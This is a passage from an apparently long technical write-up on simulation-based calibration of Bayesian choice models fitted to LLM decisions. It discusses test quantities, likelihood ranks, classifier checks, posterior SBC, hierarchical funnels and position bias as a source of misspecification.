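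The results for δ₁ and δ₂ are identical in the model without lotteries because, with three outcomes, the two utility increments sum to 1. Whenever a draw of δ₁ is below the true value, the same draw of δ₂ is above it, so if δ₁ has rank r, δ₂ has rank 999 − r. The two histograms are therefore mirror images, and the two tests are really one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances for δ₁ and δ₂ also match, at 0.023 without lotteries and 0.028 with them. The chi-square values differ slightly in the model with lotteries, most likely because some ranks fell exactly on the edge between two bins and mirroring moved them into a different bin. Helzner notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov values may look identical across models but doesn't mention the mirroring, and he counts δ₁ and δ₂ as separate tests.

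The thinning appears adequate. Helzner saved full summaries for the first ten fits of each model, and the smallest effective sample size among them was 1,328, more than the 999 draws he kept. He saved no such summaries for the other 989 fits, and because each fit used a single chain, the usual R-hat comparison between chains wasn't possible. He also didn't log divergent transitions for each fit, and recommends doing so in future.

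The run also tested a special version of the program, which draws the true values, simulates the choices and fits the model in one pass. A second program, in a separate file, fits the real choices. A typing error in that file alone would not affect these ranks, so the result applies to the second program only if both files contain the same model.

### Many parameters

Helzner tests 18 parameters in each model, or 17 without the duplicate. At the 5% level, 17 independent tests of a calibrated model would produce at least one rejection 58% of the time. The single rejection, for one entry of β in the model with lotteries, is therefore unremarkable.

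A researcher could lower the p-value threshold for each test, for example to 0.05/17 (about 0.003), but this makes real errors harder to detect. Modrák and colleagues find the correction less urgent in practice, because a real error tends to disturb several related quantities by similar amounts. A simple alternative is to repeat the run with new random seeds and check only the parameter that failed. If the first failure was due to chance, the parameter has a 5% probability of failing again.

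Testing more quantities isn't always informative. For example, the ranks of log α are identical to those of α, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the draws. But quantities that combine several parameters, or parameters and data, can reveal errors that tests of single parameters miss.

### The cost of a thousand fits

SBC takes a lot of computation because every replicate needs its own fit. Each of Helzner's fits takes 5,994 steps including the warm-up, so 999 fits take about six million steps per model. The model is small, and a fit to real data with four chains takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. Helzner estimates that reproducing the whole study would take about a night on an eight-core computer, with SBC using more of that time than any other part. The fits don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel.

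Keeping fewer draws reduces computation less than one might expect. Modrák and colleagues point out that every fit needs a warm-up and that checking convergence takes at least 100 effective draws anyway. They see little benefit in keeping many more than 100 draws unless a researcher can run many thousands of replicates. By this standard, Helzner could have used L = 99. With the same warm-up and thinning, each fit would then have taken 2,394 steps, 60% fewer. Using the freed computation to run more replicates would have made the tests more sensitive.

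A few dozen replicates are enough to expose a gross error, such as a wrong sign in the likelihood, so a researcher can start with a small run and fix any such error before running a thousand. *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018), a blog post introducing the method, stresses that an algorithm needs checking every time someone applies it to a new type of problem. Helzner's 999 replicates used five features per option and a prior for α with a median of 1. His insurance task uses 32 features and a prior with a median near 20, so that posterior would need its own full SBC run.

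## What uniform ranks leave undetected

The ranks for α, β and δ can be perfectly uniform when the posterior is badly wrong, however many replicates the researcher runs. They can also be uniform when the posterior is correct but too wide to be useful. Better test quantities can expose a wrong posterior, but no rank test can show whether a correct posterior is informative.

### A program that returns the prior

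If a bug makes a program ignore the choice data, its "posterior" is always the prior. In each replicate, the true value and the L draws that the program returns are then all independent draws from the prior, so the rank of the true value is uniform. The rank of any quantity computed from the parameters alone is also uniform.

Modrák and colleagues prove that a program can also pass SBC while ignoring only part of the data. If it computes the correct posterior from the rest, it passes on every quantity that doesn't depend on the omitted observations. A program for Helzner's model with lotteries could therefore ignore every lottery choice and still pass on all 18 parameters.

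Modrák and colleagues remove this limitation of SBC, which several earlier papers treated as permanent, by ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters. Their default is the joint likelihood, the probability of all the simulated data under the model. The researcher computes the likelihood of the simulated choices under the true parameters and under each posterior draw, then takes the number of draws with a lower likelihood than the true parameters as the rank. If the posterior is correct, this rank is uniform too. If the program returns the prior, the true parameters usually explain the choices better than the draws do, so their likelihood ranks too high.

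Ranking the logarithm of the likelihood gives the same order and is safer, because the product of hundreds of probabilities can be too small for a computer to store.

### A worked example with one answer

Let θ be the probability that an LLM answers yes to a question, and suppose it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The LLM answers once. A faulty program ignores the answer and returns a single draw from the prior.

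Ranking θ itself does not detect the error. Half the time the draw equals the true value, and the researcher breaks the tie at random. Otherwise the true value is equally likely to be the larger or the smaller of the two. It therefore ranks higher with probability 0.5, as it would with a correct posterior.

Now rank the likelihood. The LLM gives the answer that θ makes more likely 80% of the time, so the true θ has a likelihood of 0.8 in 80% of replicates and 0.2 in the rest. When the draw is the other value of θ, the two likelihoods are swapped, so the true value has the higher one with probability 0.8. Including the ties, the true value ranks higher with probability

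$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65.$$

In 100 replicates, the true value should rank higher about 65 times instead of 50, a difference of three standard errors.

Splitting the replicates by answer reveals the error. The true θ ranks above the draw with probability 0.65 when the answer is yes and 0.35 when it is no, which averages to 0.5. The likelihood equals θ after a yes and 1 − θ after a no, so ranking by likelihood instead of θ reverses the order in the second group. Both groups then give 0.65, and the errors no longer cancel.

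Modrák and colleagues also prove that one test quantity would detect any error at all. It is the ratio of the correct posterior density to the density that the program actually produces. Nobody can use it directly, because it requires the correct posterior. But when the program returns the prior, Bayes' rule turns the ratio into

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{p(\theta)} = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)}{p(y)}.$$

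The denominator p(y) is the same for every draw in a replicate, so ranking the draws by likelihood gives the same result as ranking them by the ideal quantity. For other errors, the likelihood is only a rough substitute.

### How quickly the likelihood finds missing data

Modrák and colleagues measured this on a model with two unknown means. The data are pairs of normal observations with a correlation of 0.8, and the correct posterior has a simple formula, so they could introduce specific errors. The ranks of the two means showed no lasting sign of any of these:

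| Error | Joint likelihood of all the data | Likelihood of the first observation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | Large discrepancy after a handful of replicates | Large discrepancy after a handful of replicates |
| Ignores the first of 3 observations | Reliable detection after about 20 replicates | A larger discrepancy than the joint likelihood |
| Ignores the first of 20 observations | Small discrepancy even after 1,000 replicates | Fairly quick detection |

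A study with 300 choices is closer to the last row. If a loop starts at the second choice instead of the first, the ranks of the joint likelihood will almost certainly not reveal it. The posterior will hardly change either, so the bug does little harm. Errors in data-handling code tend to affect identifiable parts of a dataset, such as the first problem, the last one, or all problems with four options. Ranking the likelihood of those choices separately is an easy precaution.

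Modrák and colleagues show that an even mixture of the prior and the correct posterior can fail SBC on the parameters, although each passes on its own. Their example uses a single yes-or-no observation with a uniform prior on the probability of yes. The failure is small, with a largest distance of 0.023 between the ECDF of the parameter ranks and the diagonal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band becomes that narrow only after about 3,400 replicates. For the likelihood ranks, the distance is 0.125, and the band becomes that narrow after about 120 replicates.

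Uniform parameter ranks are weak evidence that a method has learned from the data when its posterior stays near the prior. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) runs SBC on approximate posteriors, with 1,000 replicates of 500 draws each. Most of the methods have nearly uniform ranks on a Gaussian test problem, which the paper attributes to settings that pull the posterior towards the prior.

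Helzner ranked only the parameters, so his SBC run can't rule out a program that ignores some choices. His recovery experiments provide some of the missing evidence. The estimates of α followed the true values, which they would not have done if the program returned the prior. Intervals for α from 25 ordinary and 25 lottery choices were only 1.4% wider than those from 50 ordinary choices. If the program ignored lotteries, they would have been about 16% wider, the same width as intervals from 25 ordinary choices alone.

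### When the error is in the prior

The likelihood is much less useful when a program uses the data correctly but has the wrong prior. The ordered probabilities from the Stan forum, described earlier, are an example. Modrák and colleagues tested the faulty version with four probabilities in increasing order and ten observations. The smallest probability and the log prior density revealed the error fastest, while the likelihood was slow to reveal it.

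Stan samples unconstrained or simply constrained numbers, which the program converts into ordered probabilities. The conversion stretches some regions and compresses others, so the program must multiply the density by a correction factor called the Jacobian determinant. Using the wrong exponent in that factor is equivalent to multiplying the intended prior by 1/x₁, where x₁ is the smallest probability. The program therefore gives too much weight to values of x₁ near zero, and the true x₁ ranks too high. Ten observations provide little information about x₁, so the change barely affects the likelihood.

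The utilities in a choice model are also ordered numbers with fixed limits, so a researcher who writes a custom conversion for them could make the same mistake. Helzner avoids this risk by using Stan's built-in type for increments that sum to 1, for which Stan supplies the correction. In his model, ranking the individual increments is a better test than ranking the prior density of δ. The prior is flat, so every draw has the same density and random tie-breaking makes the ranks uniform whatever the program does.

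Ranking both the parameters and the likelihood still leaves some errors undetected. With one yes-or-no observation, a program could produce posteriors that are too narrow after a no and too wide, by a matching amount, after a yes, and the ranks of both quantities would be uniform. Modrák and colleagues could construct many such examples but found it hard to think of a realistic bug that would cause one. They recommend ranking the parameters, the joint likelihood and only a few quantities that matter for the study, because every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

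### Correct margins, wrong joint distribution

Ranking parameters one at a time tests only each parameter's marginal (individual) distribution. A program can get all of these right and still be wrong about how the parameters vary together.

Suppose the correct posterior for two parameters is normal, with a variance of 1 for each and a correlation of −0.9. A faulty program reports the right mean and variance for each parameter but treats them as independent. The variance of their sum should be 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, but the program gives 2:

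| Quantity | Correct variance | Variance from the program | Coverage of its 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either parameter | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Sum | 0.2 | 2 | Almost 100% |
| Difference | 3.8 | 2 | 77% |

The rank histograms for the two parameters are flat. The histogram for their sum has a tall peak in the middle, which would be visible with about 30 replicates, and the histogram for their difference is U-shaped.

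This error is easy to make after fitting. Saving each parameter's draws in a separate file and shuffling the files differently preserves the marginal distributions but destroys the correlations. Some approximate methods also lose correlations by design. Mean-field variational inference, for example, replaces the posterior with a product of separate distributions, one for each parameter. In its usual form it would also shrink each variance in this example from 1 to 0.19, so the ranks of single parameters would reveal the error.

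In choice models, the most important correlation is between α and the gaps in expected utility. The choices determine only their product, so draws with a high α tend to have small gaps. The logarithm of the product is the sum of their logarithms, so the example above applies here too. Suppose the posterior median is 20 for α and 0.1 for the gap between two claims. Suppose also that the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the correlation between the logarithms is −0.9. The product then has a median of 2, so the LLM picks the better claim with probability 0.88. The correct 90% interval for that probability runs from 0.84 to 0.92. If the correlation is lost, the interval runs from 0.75 to 0.97.

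Ranking the product of α and the gap would expose the problem. For a pair of options, this gives the same result as ranking the predicted probability of choosing one over the other, because that probability always rises with the product. A researcher can therefore pick two claims from the design and use the predicted choice probability as a test quantity, which is also easier to interpret than an entry of β.

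In the model with two means, Modrák and colleagues introduced the same kind of error by replacing a correlation of 0.8 with independence. The ranks of the means stayed uniform, but those of the sum, difference, product and likelihood revealed the error fairly quickly. The joint likelihood revealed it first.

Quantities that combine parameters can make errors in single parameters easier to see. In another test on three observations, Modrák and colleagues shifted the posterior for each mean by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3, drawn separately for each mean and replicate. The correct posterior standard deviation of each mean was 0.5, so the shift made typical errors 17% larger than the posterior implied. The difference between the means had a correct standard deviation of 0.32, because the means were positively correlated, and its typical errors became 67% larger than implied.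 The shifts showed up noticeably sooner in the difference and the likelihood-based quantities than in the means.

Ranking a derived quantity tests the draws that go into it but not the formula. Sennhenn-Reulen (2025), in *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks*, gives a forestry example in which the logarithm of expected tree growth varies between stands with variance σ². Average growth across stands for a tree of a given diameter is the growth at a stand effect of zero multiplied by exp(σ²/2). A researcher who just sets the stand effect to zero omits this factor and, with σ = 0.5, gets a result 12% too low. SBC would not detect the error, because the researcher applies the same wrong formula to the true parameters and to the draws. Sennhenn-Reulen proposes comparing the calculated quantity with outcomes simulated for an explicitly defined population.

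### Training a classifier to find the error

Choosing test quantities by hand requires some idea of what might be wrong. Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, train a classifier to look for the error instead. Their method starts with the same simulations as SBC:

1. Label the true parameters in each replicate "true" and the posterior draws "draw", and attach the simulated data to both.
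2. Train a classifier, such as a neural network, to predict the label from the parameters and the data.
3. Measure how well it predicts the labels in replicates that it didn't see in training.

If the posterior is correct, the true parameters and the posterior draws have the same distribution given the data, so a classifier that can tell them apart better than chance shows that the posterior is wrong.

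In the example with one answer, a classifier could label θ "true" whenever it matches the answer, meaning 0.8 with a yes or 0.2 with a no. The true θ matches 80% of the time and a draw from the prior matches 50% of the time, so the classifier labels 80% of true values and 50% of draws correctly. Its average accuracy is 65% when the two labels are weighted equally. A classifier given only θ could do no better than 50%.

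The best possible classifier depends only on the ratio of the correct density to the program's density, a test quantity that Modrák and colleagues proved would detect any error. Training a classifier on simulations therefore approximates that quantity. Yao and Domke suggest giving the classifier the likelihood and the ranks as extra inputs, so that it doesn't have to learn them.

The p-value comes from shuffling the labels within each held-out replicate many times and counting how often the classifier scores at least as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. This test is valid for any number of replicates and any classifier, although a poor classifier will miss errors. It also covers all the parameters at once, so it needs no correction for testing each one separately.

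Yao and Domke compared the classifier with chi-square tests on SBC ranks, using a normal model in which they knew the correct posterior. When they shifted the posterior mean or rescaled the covariance, the classifier detected the error more often, whatever its size. In some cases it did as well as SBC with ten times as many simulations. The comparison favours the classifier in two ways. The errors affected every parameter at once, which suits a joint test better than separate tests corrected for multiple testing. The classifier also had the exact density of the faulty posterior as an input, which MCMC doesn't provide. Its advantage could therefore be smaller for a choice model fitted in Stan.

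The classifier's score also measures the size of the error, which a p-value does not. With equal weights, it estimates a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 0.69 if they don't overlap. Yao and Domke applied it to six neural-network approximations of posteriors from a study of galaxy clustering. The estimates ranged from 0.013 to 0.076, so the approximations were detectably wrong but fairly close. A researcher who uses a fast approximation for a choice model needs to know how large the error is, since a test for perfect calibration would reject any approximation given enough simulations. Because the score is only a lower bound, a low value might also mean that the classifier wasn't good enough.

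### Calibrated but uninformative

A correct posterior passes all of these tests, even when the data contain almost no information. In the toy model, θ is drawn from a standard normal prior. If the noise in the single observation has a variance of 99 instead of 1, the exact posterior has a variance of 0.99, so the researcher learns almost nothing about θ. The posterior's 90% interval extends 1.637 either side of its mean, compared with 1.645 for the prior, and it contains the true value exactly 90% of the time. The ranks of θ and of the likelihood are uniform, and no classifier can do better than chance.

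*Simulation-Based Calibration*, Helzner's project report from May 2026, makes the mistake mentioned earlier of treating an inverted U as a sign of weak identification. It argues that a posterior which fails to concentrate around the true value is too wide, so true values must land near the middle of the draws. But the ranks depend on the posterior's width relative to the spread of the true values that could have produced the data. When the data are uninformative, those true values are nearly as spread out as the prior, so they land near the edges of a wide posterior as often as they should. In the toy model with noisy data, an inverted U would appear only if the program's posterior were wider than the correct one.

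The report predicted that δ would show this pattern in the model without lotteries, where recovery had been poor, and improve once lotteries were added. Instead, δ passed in both models, as it should if both programs are correct. Under a correct posterior, a p-value is a random number between 0 and 1, so a rise or fall between two passing models means nothing. The report's summary nevertheless says that higher p-values suggest better calibration, and it marks increases between the models.

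Elsewhere, the same report acknowledges that SBC can pass with wide posteriors as long as the width reflects the available information. It then suggests that the trade-off between β and δ might distort their joint posterior, and that a joint rank test would be better at detecting the distortion. Helzner's paper of July 2026 corrects this suggestion too. It distinguishes a wrong joint posterior, which a joint rank test could detect, from a correct one that is barely narrower than the prior. The report had conflated the two, and the trade-off is an example of the second. If β and δ compensate for each other, the correct posterior is a long ridge of combinations that explain the choices about equally well, and the true combination lies somewhere on that ridge, just like any other draw. The paper concludes that "no rank statistic, marginal or joint, measures informativeness."

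Contraction and interval width do measure it. In the toy model with noisy data, contraction is 0.01, which immediately shows the problem. Researchers can also compute contraction for combinations of parameters, and this can reveal a trade-off that the separate parameters hide. Suppose the two parameters with a posterior correlation of −0.9 had independent priors with a variance of 4 each:

| Quantity | Prior variance | Posterior variance | Contraction |
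|---|---|---|---|
| Either parameter | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 8 | 0.2 | 0.975 |
| Difference | 8 | 3.8 | 0.525 |

The data constrain the sum well but the difference much less. For a choice model, the corresponding check would compare the contraction of log α with that of the log of the product of α and a typical gap. If the product contracts much more than α, the choices are informative about behaviour, but α and the gaps are hard to separate.

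Both measures can be computed for real data as well as simulations, because neither requires the true value. In Helzner's 20 fits to LLM choices, the posterior widths for log α given earlier correspond to a contraction of 0.85 to 0.92. The intervals are still fairly wide in absolute terms. The top of a 90% interval for α is typically 2 to 2.6 times the bottom, so the intervals could not separate two LLMs whose α values differ by 20%.

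This contraction is evidence, as Helzner says, that the posteriors come from the data and do not simply repeat the prior on α. But it doesn't show which assumptions helped to narrow the posterior, and in these designs the prior on β is one of them.

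## Checking the inference near the observed data

Prior SBC, the version of simulation-based calibration described so far, draws the true parameters from the prior. A pass therefore reflects average performance over the datasets that the prior can produce, but a researcher with 300 choices from one LLM needs the software to work on that particular dataset. The shape of the posterior changes with the data, so a sampler can explore most posteriors well but still explore the researcher's posterior badly.

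### How an average hides a local error

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways prior SBC can miss such a failure. One is that opposite errors cancel. Suppose the posterior mean is half a standard deviation too high on half of the simulated datasets and equally too low on the rest. Within either half, the largest distance between the ECDF of the ranks and the diagonal is 0.197, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band becomes that narrow after about 50 replicates. Across all the datasets, the largest distance is only 0.029, and the band needs about 2,200 replicates to become that narrow.

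The other is dilution. Suppose the posterior has half the correct standard deviation on 5% of datasets and is exact on the rest. The distance then falls from 0.161 to 0.008, and the band becomes that narrow only after about 28,000 replicates, instead of 70. A researcher whose real data belonged to the 5% would get a clean result from prior SBC and then report intervals half as wide as they should be.

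Extra test quantities can sometimes expose these errors. For example, ranking the likelihood can show that the inference ignored data. But Säilynoja and colleagues point out that the right quantities can be hard to find.

### Posterior SBC step by step

Their alternative, posterior SBC, takes the true values from the posterior for the real data. For 300 choices by an LLM, it works like this:

1. Fit the model to the real choices, y_obs, and keep N roughly independent posterior draws. Each draw is the true value, θ′, for one replicate.
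2. Use each θ′ to simulate a new set of choices, y, on the same design.
3. Refit the model, with its original prior, to the real and the new choices together.
4. Thin the draws from the refit and find the rank of θ′ among them.
5. Test whether the N ranks are uniform, as in prior SBC.

This works because Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether the data arrive all at once or in two batches. The posterior from the first batch acts as the prior for the second:

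$$p(\theta \mid y_{\text{obs}}, y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y_{\text{obs}}).$$

θ′ is therefore also a draw from the posterior given both batches, and its rank is uniform for the same reason as in prior SBC.

### Why the observed data stay in the refit

A researcher might be tempted to refit the model to the new choices alone, as in prior SBC. The toy model with one observation and a noise variance of 1 shows what goes wrong. If the real observation is 2, the posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/2, so the values of θ′ average 1. The table shows the z-scores of θ′ in the refitted posterior, which is exact in both rows:

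| Data in the refit | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Mean z-score | SD of z-scores | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and new | (2 + y)/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| New only | y/2 | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 86% |

If the refit leaves out the real observation, it uses a prior centred on 0, although the values of θ′ are centred on 1. The prior pulls the estimates towards 0, so they average only 0.5, and the test would indicate a fault in software that works correctly.

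Cai and colleagues work through this problem for a version of their recalibration method that both shifts and rescales the posterior. They consider drawing the true values from the posterior and changing nothing else, so each refit uses only the new data. In the toy model, recalibrating this way turns an exact posterior into a wrong one. For a real observation y, the mean moves from y/2 to 3y/4, which halves the shrinkage, and the standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.61. If y is 2, the recalibrated 90% interval runs from 0.49 to 2.51 and contains only 75% of the exact posterior probability.

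More data weakens the distortion only gradually. With 100 observations that average 2, the mean z-score is still 0.20. Cai and colleagues think the procedure could work approximately for hierarchical models with many groups, because the groups' parameters together resemble a sample from the group-level distribution. They demonstrate the failure in the simple model but don't test the hierarchical case.

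Posterior SBC avoids this failure by using the posterior as the prior both when drawing the true values and when refitting. However, Cai and colleagues note that it checks a different posterior from the one the researcher will report. With 300 real choices and 300 simulated ones, the refit uses 600 choices, so its posterior is narrower. If that difference is a concern, Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using only part of the real data in the first fit. With 150 real choices and 150 simulated ones, the refit would use 300 choices, as many as the real study.

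### Errors that posterior SBC can miss

The test can work even if the first fit is wrong. If the sampler distorts either posterior, the two will usually be inconsistent and the ranks won't be uniform. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that a biased method would stay consistent as data are added.

That argument concerns samplers, under the assumption that the model code is correct. A mistake in the prior does stay consistent across fits. In the toy model with the mistyped prior, both the first fit and the refit use the wrong prior, so the second posterior is exactly the right update of the first, and the ranks are uniform. Prior SBC can detect this mistake because it draws the true values from the intended prior.

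If the computation is exact, posterior SBC also passes when the model is wrong about the LLM, because every step after the first fit assumes the model is correct. It therefore complements prior SBC and posterior predictive checks. For a new choice model, it is sensible to use prior SBC first to find coding errors, then posterior SBC to test the sampler on the real data.

### One hierarchical model written in two ways

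A hierarchical model estimates many groups at once by treating their parameters as draws from a common distribution. Säilynoja and colleagues tested one with 50 groups of five observations:

$$y_{ij} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu_j, \sigma), \qquad \mu_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu_0, \tau).$$

Here μⱼ is the mean of group j, σ is the standard deviation within groups, and τ is the standard deviation between group means. The centred version of the program samples the group means directly. The non-centred version samples standardised deviations zⱼ and computes μⱼ = μ₀ + τzⱼ. The two versions are mathematically equivalent.

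They ran 500 replicates of prior SBC on each version, then 500 of posterior SBC on each of two simulated datasets. They ranked μ₀, τ, σ and the joint log-likelihood:

| Test | Centred version | Non-centred version |
|---|---|---|
| Prior SBC | Passed | Passed |
| Posterior SBC, data with τ = 1.96 and σ = 0.06 | Passed | Failed for μ₀ and τ |
| Posterior SBC, data with τ = 0.06 and σ = 1.96 | Failed, with τ too high | Passed, with a hint that τ was too high |

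The failures come from funnels, narrow regions of the posterior like the one in the eight-schools model. When τ is 0.06 and σ is 1.96, five observations determine a group mean only to within about 0.88. The estimates of the group means therefore depend mostly on the common distribution, and as τ approaches zero, all 50 means must lie close to μ₀. The centred sampler rarely enters this region, so it overestimates τ.

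When σ is 0.06, five observations determine each group mean to within about 0.03. Because the group means can vary so little, any change in μ₀ or τ requires matching changes in all 50 values of zⱼ. This makes the posterior narrow and hard to sample in the non-centred parameterisation, but easy to sample in the centred one.

Prior SBC rarely tests conditions this extreme. The 5th percentile of the prior on τ is 0.06 and the 95th percentile of the prior on σ is 1.96, so only about one prior draw in 400 has a τ that low and a σ that high. A run of 500 replicates would include one or two such draws.

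The usual diagnostics did give warnings during prior SBC. Many fits of both versions had a high R-hat, and 12% of the centred version's fits had divergent transitions. A researcher who read these warnings would not have trusted the uniform ranks. Posterior SBC also showed the direction of the error, and that σ was reasonably well calibrated even where τ was not. It could also help when the diagnostics miss a problem. Säilynoja and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which R-hat failed to reveal bias in a funnel even with very long chains.

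### Computing time

Posterior SBC needs as many refits as prior SBC, and each refit has more data. It can still be faster, because the real data rule out parameter values that make fitting slow. Säilynoja and colleagues compared the two methods on the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. The data were counts of hare and lynx pelts from 1900 to 1920:

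| | Replicates | Total time | Time per replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior SBC | 250 | 6.5 hours | 94 seconds |
| Posterior SBC | 500 | 2.5 hours, plus 10 seconds for the first fit | 18 seconds |

The priors allowed combinations of parameters that gave unrealistic populations and posteriors with two separate peaks. The ranks of the joint log-likelihood left the 95% band in prior SBC but stayed inside it in posterior SBC, even though the larger number of replicates made the posterior test stricter. The failure in prior SBC came from datasets that looked little like the real one, and a researcher who relied on it might have spent days repairing a model that already worked on the pelt data.

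Neural posterior estimation makes the refits much faster. A researcher simulates many parameter values and datasets, then trains a neural network on them to produce the posterior for any new dataset. Training takes time, but each later fit usually takes well under a second, so a full SBC run takes seconds. Fast checks are useful here because the method has no counterpart to R-hat or divergent transitions, and the network may be inaccurate on real data that differ from its training data.

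Säilynoja and colleagues tried posterior SBC on drift-diffusion models, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision. They trained networks for two such models that combine decisions with brain recordings, and used two real datasets. The refit in posterior SBC uses twice as many observations, so they first ran prior SBC at both sample sizes, with satisfactory results. Posterior SBC still showed a minor problem in one model on one dataset. The other model was badly miscalibrated on both datasets for the average time the brain takes to encode what a person sees.

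### Near-identical LLM agents

Many studies treat copies of one LLM as separate participants and fit a hierarchical model to the group. The copies share the same weights and prompt, so they differ only through random sampling and the events of each session. The true variance between them is close to zero, similar to the dataset with τ = 0.06, where the centred version failed.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, which studies whether LLMs infer what an opponent believes and intends. In one of their games, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by predicting the employer's choice. Sixty-seven people and seven groups of 49 to 100 LLM agents played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm.

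The hierarchical models draw each agent's learning rate and other parameters from a group-level distribution with a mean and a precision. A high precision means a low variance. When Sohail and colleagues first fitted the LLM groups with the priors they used for people, the group-level estimates were unstable. They replaced the flat prior on the group mean with a weakly informative one centred on 0.5 and kept the prior on the precision. The estimated variance between agents was near zero in every LLM group.

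The new prior may well have stabilised the group means, but it doesn't remove the narrow region, which comes from the small variance. Prior SBC would rarely test that region. With a group mean of 0.5, the prior on the precision gives a between-agent standard deviation below 0.05 in only about one in 20,000 draws. If the LLM groups are that uniform, 1,000 replicates would probably include no similar group.

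Sohail and colleagues ran several checks on the hierarchical models:

- R-hat was below 1.01 and the effective sample size above 400 for all reported parameters.
- They compared models by how well each predicted choices left out of the fit.
- They simulated whole games from the posterior and compared the rates of working and switching, and the average payoff, with the real ones.

They also report good to excellent parameter recovery, but for the models of another game, rock-paper-scissors. They fitted those models to one participant at a time by maximum likelihood, so the result provides no evidence about the group-level variance. In the main text, they mention no parameter recovery, coverage study or SBC for the hierarchical models. JAGS, the software they used, doesn't report divergent transitions, so the main evidence that the sampler explored the narrow region is R-hat and the effective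 sample size.

This gap doesn't affect the comparisons of payoffs, which don't use the posterior. In four of the LLM groups, the best model beat a baseline without learning by more than 20 standard errors, and a modest sampling error is unlikely to reverse that. Claims about how parameters vary between agents are much weaker. Sohail and colleagues related each agent's parameters to its behaviour and concluded that the results were interpretable only for people, because the LLM agents differed too little.

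The simulated games also showed that the best-fitting model, a simple reinforcement learner, worked far more often than the agents did when it played whole games by itself. It worked in 66% of rounds, compared with 1.4% for DeepSeek agents with the standard prompt. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 59% and 4.8%. Posterior SBC could not have detected this mismatch, because it tests the computation and not the model.

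To run posterior SBC on one of these groups, a researcher would draw all the parameters from the posterior, simulate a second game for every agent, refit the model to both games, and rank the group mean, the precision and the likelihood. A simpler option is to give all the copies the same parameters, which removes the group-level variance and its funnel. That loses little if the copies are interchangeable, which the researcher can check by comparing the variation in their behaviour with the variation the simpler model predicts.

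### Reusing an SBC result for another LLM

Running SBC for every LLM in a study takes a lot of computation, so researchers may want to reuse a result. Helzner ran SBC for the insurance task with GPT-4o and applied the result to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the two fits used the same program, the same prior and the same method for turning assessments into features. He ran SBC again for the urn task because it has four outcomes instead of three and a different prior on α.

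He describes this reuse as a convention, not a theorem. SBC keeps the features fixed while it simulates choices, but GPT-4o and Claude wrote different assessments of the same claims, so their features differ and the result carries over only approximately. The same is true within a single LLM, since each sampling temperature produces new assessments and new features.

How well a result carries over from one LLM to another depends on the kind of error. A wrong sign or a mistyped prior is an error in the program, so it would usually show up with either set of features. A pass for GPT-4o is therefore good evidence that the program is also right for Claude. Sampling problems depend on the shape of the posterior, which changes with the features and the choices, so a pass for one LLM is much weaker evidence that the sampler works for another.

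Helzner has some direct evidence that the sampler worked for α. R-hat for α was acceptable in all 20 fits to real choices, although it was slightly too high for some other parameters in four of them. Twelve fits had a few divergent transitions, 34 in total. He refitted all 20 conditions with stricter sampler settings, which removed the divergences and moved the medians of α by at most 0.06 posterior standard deviations. His 20 recovery replicates per combination of LLM and task are too few to test whether ranks are uniform.

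Even a new prior SBC run with Claude's own features would provide little information about the relevant range of α. Claude's estimates start at about the 90th percentile of the insurance prior, so only about 100 of 999 replicates would have a true α that high. Posterior SBC would concentrate every replicate in that range, using Claude's features and real choices. Running 100 replicates for each of the 20 conditions would take 2,000 refits. If each took a minute on one core, an eight-core computer would finish in a little over four hours. With 100 replicates per condition, the check could detect intervals half as wide as they should be, but not a 10% error in width.

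## When the LLM does not behave as the model assumes

Recovery experiments, coverage studies and both kinds of SBC simulate choosers that follow the fitted model, so they can succeed even if the LLM behaves quite differently.

A model is misspecified when it does not match the process that produced the data. If no parameter values reproduce the LLM's choice probabilities, there is no true α to recover. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* explains that inference then targets a "pseudo-true" value, the one that brings the model as close as possible to the real process. With enough data, the posterior narrows around that value just as it would around a true one.

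### Simulating from a rival process

A researcher who suspects a particular mismatch can repeat the recovery experiment with choices simulated from another process that the LLM might plausibly follow, while keeping the fitted model the same. If that process also has an α, the researcher can record the bias of the estimates and how often the intervals contain the true value.

In a simple example from outside choice modelling, Bürkner and colleagues drew two groups of 40 observations from the same heavily skewed distribution and compared them with a t-test, which assumes normal data. The groups had equal means and variances, so the p-values should have been uniform, but they were far from uniform.

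Position bias is an obvious rival process for an LLM. Suppose an LLM has an α of 20, but the option listed first gets an extra 2 in its log-odds. Every problem has two options whose known expected utilities differ by 0.1, and the researcher shows each order equally often. Without the bias, the LLM would take the better option 88% of the time. With it, the rate is 98% when the better option comes first and 50% when it comes second, for an average of 74%. A model with no term for position needs an α of 10.5 to predict 74%. With 300 choices and little influence from the prior, the 90% interval would run from about 8.3 to 12.7, so it would almost never contain 20. Counterbalancing the order, as Helzner did, keeps the bias from favouring a particular claim, but the bias still lowers the estimate of α.

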